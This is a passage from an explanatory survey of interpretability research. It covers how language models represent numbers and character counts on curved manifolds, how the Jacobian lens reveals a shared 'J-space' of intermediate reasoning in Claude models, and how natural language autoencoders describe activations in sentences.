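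Researchers still disagree about how much of the computation the helix explains. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for sums that begin with 9 or 95, which periodic waves don't describe well. Even in GPT-J, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size at predicting the effect on multiplication by 1.5. The graph for 36 + 59 also has more structure than a bag of separate rules, since its rules feed into one another in stages. There is good evidence that these models have an algorithm for addition in the sense of a shared representation that successive layers transform in a regular way, but nobody has found one exact procedure that they use for every pair of numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers could predict arithmetic accuracy from how closely the representation of the answer followed sine waves, as one would expect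 if models rely on the waves.

However, waves in a model's number embeddings do not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the last-digit probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It scored about 0 on those of an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger.

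Number embeddings can contain a periodic signal even when no probe can read the last digit from them. Suppose each number's embedding is its last digit plus its tens digit. The average embedding of all the numbers with a given last digit rises with that digit, which produces a periodic signal. But 36 and 63 both get the value 9, so no probe can recover the last digit. Fu and colleagues found that transformers developed readable digits only when the training text showed numbers with related words and with one another. When they replaced every number in the text with a random one, the periodic signal remained but the probes did no better than chance. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching results are therefore much stronger evidence than the periodic signal that led them to the helix.

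### Counting characters to the edge of a line

Old emails, source code and legal rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model continuing them has to predict where each line ends. Its tokens don't come with character counts, and nothing marks the margin. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model was predicting line breaks in the right places with high probability.

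In the main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves room for 8. The next word would be "aluminum", which takes up 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines, compare the two to find the space left, and compare that space with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

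Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, because the curve also moves fairly steadily in one direction as the count rises. Replacing the part of the activation in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. Removing that part raised the loss substantially only at line breaks.

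Several attention heads in the first layer combine to produce the character count. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output amounts to a rough estimate of the count, based on about four characters per token and corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but because the heads cover different ranges, their sum is curved. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

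Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. The model stores the width at the line breaks, on a similar curve. A boundary head computes its query from the current count and its key from the width. The query and key matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count of 42 lines up with a width of about 50, and a count of 92 with a width of about 100. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when only a few characters remain.

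### Why a curve works better than a line

The advantage is easiest to see with a single circle. If each character corresponds to 2° and the head rotates the count by 16°, or eight characters, the score for count i and width k is cos(2(k − i − 8)°), which depends only on the room left, k − i. If the model stored both numbers along straight lines instead, the score would be proportional to their product.

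| Characters so far | Line width | Room left | Score with lines | Score with a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | −0.17 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.72 |

With straight lines, the third row scores twice as high as the first, although it has far more room left, so no threshold could separate nearly full lines of text from the rest. The circle gets this right, but its score of 0.72 for the last row is too high for a line with 30 characters to spare. If we add a second circle on which each character is worth 10° and average the two scores, the last row's score falls to −0.02 and the first two rows stay at 1. Each extra circle uses two more dimensions and makes the comparison sharper. The model's curve isn't made of exact circles, but waves explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the best possible set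 of directions.

A line also requires vectors of very different lengths. If neighbouring counts are spaced far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and the model's rescaling steps would remove much of that difference. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well separated.

At the opposite extreme, giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions instead of six, and small errors would matter more. The count in early layers is typically off by about five characters. On a curve, a small error leads to a nearby point, but with perpendicular directions, 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 142. Packing the counts into six dimensions does cause some interference. As counts get further apart, their similarity drops below zero and then rises slightly again, but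 the softmax in the attention step keeps these false matches small.

A dictionary of sparse features breaks the curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each covering a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with wider ranges for higher counts. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. Researchers call this arrangement tiling. The ten features reproduce the curve well, with slight kinks where one takes over from another, as when short straight pieces approximate a bend.

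### From the room left to the line break

A single boundary head can give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses sets of about three heads, each with a different rotation. Together they give a distinct output for every distance that matters. After finding the first of these heads, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head could not produce the necessary curve.

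The final step, comparing the room left on the line with the length of the next word, is much simpler. Late in the model, these two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word is too long to fit, and the model should break the line, from the rest. In the example, 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, which puts it on the line-break side of the boundary. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions separated the places where a new line should start from the others with an AUC of 0.91.

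Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to disrupt it. In listings of changes to computer code, where "@@" marks a new starting point, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and many of these also drew attention away from the line break.

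Features were important to these discoveries, even though the final explanation is geometric. Gurnee and colleagues first tried ordinary probes and patching without success, partly because they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't store separately. They learned what to look for from features in an attribution graph. But an explanation using ten count features, a similar set for line width and all the connections between them is needlessly complicated when one rotation describes the same thing. They call this added complexity a "complexity tax". They haven't worked out how the model combines several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens.

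### Is a feature one direction?

Character counts don't fit the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. No single direction represents "how many characters", and the directions for particular counts belong to one curve whose shape matters to the computation. The same is true of the number helix. Much of the linear picture still holds, though, because both curves lie in low-dimensional subspaces, a layer can add them to the residual stream, and attention heads transform them with ordinary matrices.

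Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose replacing directions with manifolds, which here means curved shapes with few dimensions. In this view, an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold in use. A single-direction feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. In Llama3.1-8B they found curved shapes for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

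A sparse autoencoder could represent such a shape with a small group of features that are all active for every point and whose strengths give the point's position, or with separate features for different regions. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mostly mix the two, with many redundant features of varying selectivity, which they call dilution. In tests on artificial data with known shapes, the small groups appeared only when the number of active features was about right.

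This would explain several of the method's known problems. Two training runs can divide the same curve in different places and produce different features. Steering with one feature often fails, because strengthening a "Wednesday" feature makes the activation longer instead of moving it round the circle towards Thursday. A feature that covers part of a curve may also be hard to interpret without its neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This recovered both known and new shapes without labelled data. It doesn't recover information that a dictionary leaves out, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether these shapes are strictly manifolds.

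Features don't always change much with dictionary size. Dictionaries of different sizes divided Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count into very similar ranges, although some features split further according to line width.

It is also unclear how common such tidy curves are. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found curves with tiling when the model could work out the quantity from the current token, but less orderly representations when it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count is an exception, since it depends on every token in the line. The model may have learned to count so precisely because line breaks are very common in training text. *Chasing the Counting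 Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task in open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does it. Automatic descriptions of the features also sometimes failed to mention counting, so a researcher who searched by label could miss the curve.

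## Intermediate steps of reasoning in Claude's J-space

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit before it has an answer. Lindsey and colleagues used the same attribution graphs to find intermediate results in tasks that don't involve arithmetic. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can identify the state, then recall its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Both groups feed into a feature for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step recall with a shortcut.

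The model also plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line that ended in "habit".

Each of these graphs covers a single prompt, so the first one shows that "Texas" led to "Austin", but not whether the model would use the same representation of Texas to answer a question about the state's governor. A model could have a separate representation for each kind of question, or a single one that many circuits can use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude models have shared representations of this kind. They borrow the idea from global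 workspace theory, in which specialised systems in the brain share information through a small common channel. Neuroscientists developed the theory to explain conscious access in people, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether language models have experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method looks for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. It starts from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry records how much one number in the final residual stream would change if one number at an earlier layer rose slightly. The researchers average these tables:

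Jˡ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hˡ(t)

Here hˡ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. On a single passage, the Jacobian reflects both a concept's general effect on the model's words and how the model uses the concept in that passage. Averaging leaves mostly the general effect.

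To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(hˡ) = softmax(U · norm(Jˡhˡ))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, without first multiplying it by Jˡ. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers may store the same concept along a different direction. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the unembedding reads "spider" from the first and "table" from the second. If an activation in a middle layer is (0.5, 3), the logit lens gives "table". But if later layers usually swap the two coordinates, Jˡ turns the activation into (3, 0.5), and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives "spider".

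Another alternative, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to match the model's final prediction, which makes it skip intermediate steps. On a prompt that leads from Mars to the colour red, the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the network. Through most of the network, the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Yet on two-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses.

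J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token. The intermediate results appear in the layers between.

### What counts as J-space

The J-lens gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the activations that are sums of positive multiples of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

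The pentagon from the toy model of superposition illustrates this limit. Its five directions lie in a plane, and combinations of two neighbouring directions reach every point in it. If only one direction can be active at a time, the space shrinks to five rays. An activation of length 1 that lies 20° from the nearest ray splits into a part along the ray, of length 0.940, and a remainder of length 0.342. The researchers split real activations in the same way, into a J-space part and a remainder.

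In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active above the level expected by chance. Together they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. They represent fewer separate ideas, because several vectors often describe the same one. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in J-space at a time, and only one or two in any layer. When all 80 words in a list were animals, nearly all of them were present after Claude had read only the first few, so J-space was evidently representing the category.

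### Replacing a spider with an ant

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, "8", but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this concept, the researchers swap the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose the spider vector is (1, 0, 0), the ant vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (3, 0.8, 2). This activation contains 2.4 times the spider vector, 1 times the ant vector, and a remainder of (0, 0, 2). Exchanging the first two amounts gives

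1 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (2.44, 1.92, 2)

In general, the swap is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V†h

where V holds the two vectors as columns, V† is its pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts c, and σ exchanges them. The researchers make the swap at every token position, across a band of layers.

After the swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "6", the number of legs on an ant. If the vector only promoted its own word, the model would have been more likely to answer "ant".

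A swap can also change a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the J-lens showed "fight" before the second line began. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

On 50 two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap could be changing the answer directly if the spider vector already contains some "8" and the ant vector some "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as expected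 if the model looks up the number of legs only after it identifies the animal.

Arithmetic provides a still better test, because the same number can play different roles. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49. Changing 21 by ordinary patching altered the answer only at around 71 per cent of the network's depth, and changing 42 only at around 79 per cent. These are the depths at which the J-lens first showed each number clearly. The researchers then made the following swaps in Sonnet 4.5:

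| Swap | New answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 to 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The first two swaps insert the same number but give different answers, so the vector for 63 can't simply encode an answer. Later layers must apply the remaining operations. Swapping the 4 or the 17 has almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside J-space.

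### One swap for several questions

If many circuits read the same representation, one swap should change the answers to several questions. In the published example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53 per cent. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. The evidence for a shared format is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

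Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space. Gurnee and colleagues measured this as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector. They took the measurement before intervening, so the results of the swaps could not influence it. They offer two explanations for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words. The arithmetic swaps show that some numbers pass through J-space, but those numbers were results of earlier steps.

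The weights also suggest that J-space is unusually easy for other parts of the model to use. In the middle layers, an MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions, but it amplifies the output directions of individual neurons hardly more than random ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

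Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. To test these heads, Gurnee and colleagues added a J-lens vector to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. It named the injected concept 54 per cent of the time. Removing the 1 per cent of heads that copied J-space content best reduced this to 9 per cent, while removing random heads in the same layers did not reduce it.

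### The small part that carries the answer

A model's representation of an intermediate concept extends well beyond J-space. To compare the two parts, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that imply the same concept in different ways, and subtracted the average over all concepts. The J-space part of this direction typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts:

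| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The last row explains most of the 28 per cent. Changing the remainder can lead later layers to write the new concept into J-space, which then changes the answer. When the researchers prevent this by holding the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the effect almost disappears.

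Holding those values fixed also keeps supplying the original concept, so the model receives conflicting information. The 6 per cent result therefore shows that the remainder can rarely override J-space, but the remainder may still contribute to the answer. Even so, a small share of the variance had more than twice the effect of all the rest.

A simpler task gave a similar result. The model had to choose an item, such as a sport or a country, and name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's representation for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the rest of the representation was swapped instead.

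### Tasks that don't depend on J-space

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all of these tasks, but only naming the language and reasoning from it depended on that representation. A J-lens reading therefore calls for the same caution as a linear probe, since a concept can be present without affecting the task.

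The character count used in line breaking doesn't normally appear in J-space. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count along a curve, and Sonnet 4.5 can also break lines in the right places while the J-lens shows no numbers. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model can evidently copy the count into J-space when a question requires it, but nobody has identified the mechanism.

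To test J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any token the model was about to output, since removing those would directly damage its predictions. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

In tests on 14 tasks, the model still classified sentiment, judged grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. It became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

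Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that the model can still do without J-space as mostly automatic and the others as flexible. The results don't fit this division neatly. Performance fell sharply on trivia questions, although many of them require only one fact, but not on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. This is possibly because the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question but only has to recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need J-space.

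### Does the lens build in its own result?

The J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect changing those directions to affect its words. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* objects to selecting directions this way, and argues that no control in the J-lens paper resolves the problem because every experiment relies on the same method.

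The objection is strongest against the experiments in which the model simply names a concept. It is weaker against the spider and arithmetic swaps, because nothing in the definition of the lens requires "ant" to produce "6", or 63 to produce 70 in one role and 133 in another. The logit and tuned lenses also tie directions to words, but swaps along their directions changed the answer less often. Selecting directions by words could still leave out important intermediate results not connected to any word.

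An experiment that did not use the lens also found a change at the start of the middle layers. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. J-lens readings begin to make sense at about the same depth, so the boundary is unlikely to be just an artefact of the lens.

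A second objection comes from *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of replies to the paper that Anthropic invited from outside experts and published. In one reply, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that a model can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these representations form a single system. Some might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other. The J-lens would find both kinds as long as both affected future words. The heads that copy J-space content would be evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the space.

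### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has one vector per token, but many concepts need several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot", and "blackmail" as "black". Conversely, "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" each have their own vector, although a model may represent all three as one concept. This mismatch probably explains some of the failed swaps.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix the first problem with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, then adjusted the average to get a vector for what distinguishes that word from the others. Replacing the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven vector changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer from Russian to German. Swapping the vectors for the first pieces of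 the two names could not do this. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose the words in advance.

Allowing longer words wouldn't show how items are bound to one another, which J-space as defined leaves out. For example, a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't indicate which of them belongs with which. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader.

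### Commentaries, replications and better lenses

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the experiments, call the discovery of J-space a landmark in their commentary. They are particularly struck that training produced it without anyone designing it. They also point out that their theory predicts specialised neurons with long connections in the brain, whereas J-space uses the same neurons as everything else in the model. Unlike the brain, they add, a transformer has no loops that sustain activity within a single pass.

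Some of their questions led to new experiments. In one, the model read a sentence that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country described or any other country. Removing the "France" vector from the earlier part of the middle layers hardly affected the first task, but on the second it made the model say "France" by mistake about five times as often. The model seems to need this early representation to avoid the obvious answer, but not to give it. A preliminary test used sequences whose first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that started with "violin" ended with "river". Removing J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were next to each other.

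The third commentary, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to Dehaene and colleagues' collection. Gurnee and colleagues also released their code, and anyone can try the lens on several open models through the website Neuronpedia. Independent checks are valuable because outside researchers can't examine the weights of the Claude models. It is still unclear how well each result, such as the 70 per cent success rate of the two-step swaps, carries over to other models.

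Other researchers have improved the lens. The R-lens replaces the ordinary gradients in the backward calculation with layerwise relevance propagation. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in its *Circuits Updates* of October 2026, adopts this change and also deals with noisy positions in the text. For example, if nine positions give a derivative of 1 and a tenth gives −19, their average is −1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard groups with poor readings. It also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In its developers' tests, it found known intermediate results more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

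### Natural language autoencoders

A ranked list of tokens can't express a thought such as "the user is probably not a native speaker". Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in sentences instead. The copy of the model that writes the description z, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a token's embedding. The copy that turns z back into an activation R(z), the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one being studied. Training reduces the average of

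‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text up to each activation. The descriptions then explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60 to 80 per cent. That is far more than J-space accounts for, but the verbaliser often gets the theme right and the details wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, it may name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

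Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, replacing "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, perhaps because the plan is spread over several tokens or matters most at another layer.

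Gurnee and colleagues compared the two methods by giving an AI agent either J-lens readings or these descriptions, and asking it to judge claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the agent did about equally well with either method. The correct answers came from the earlier work on descriptions, which probably favoured that method. In one of the other two transcripts, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens readings didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had independent evidence that the descriptions were right, because the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".
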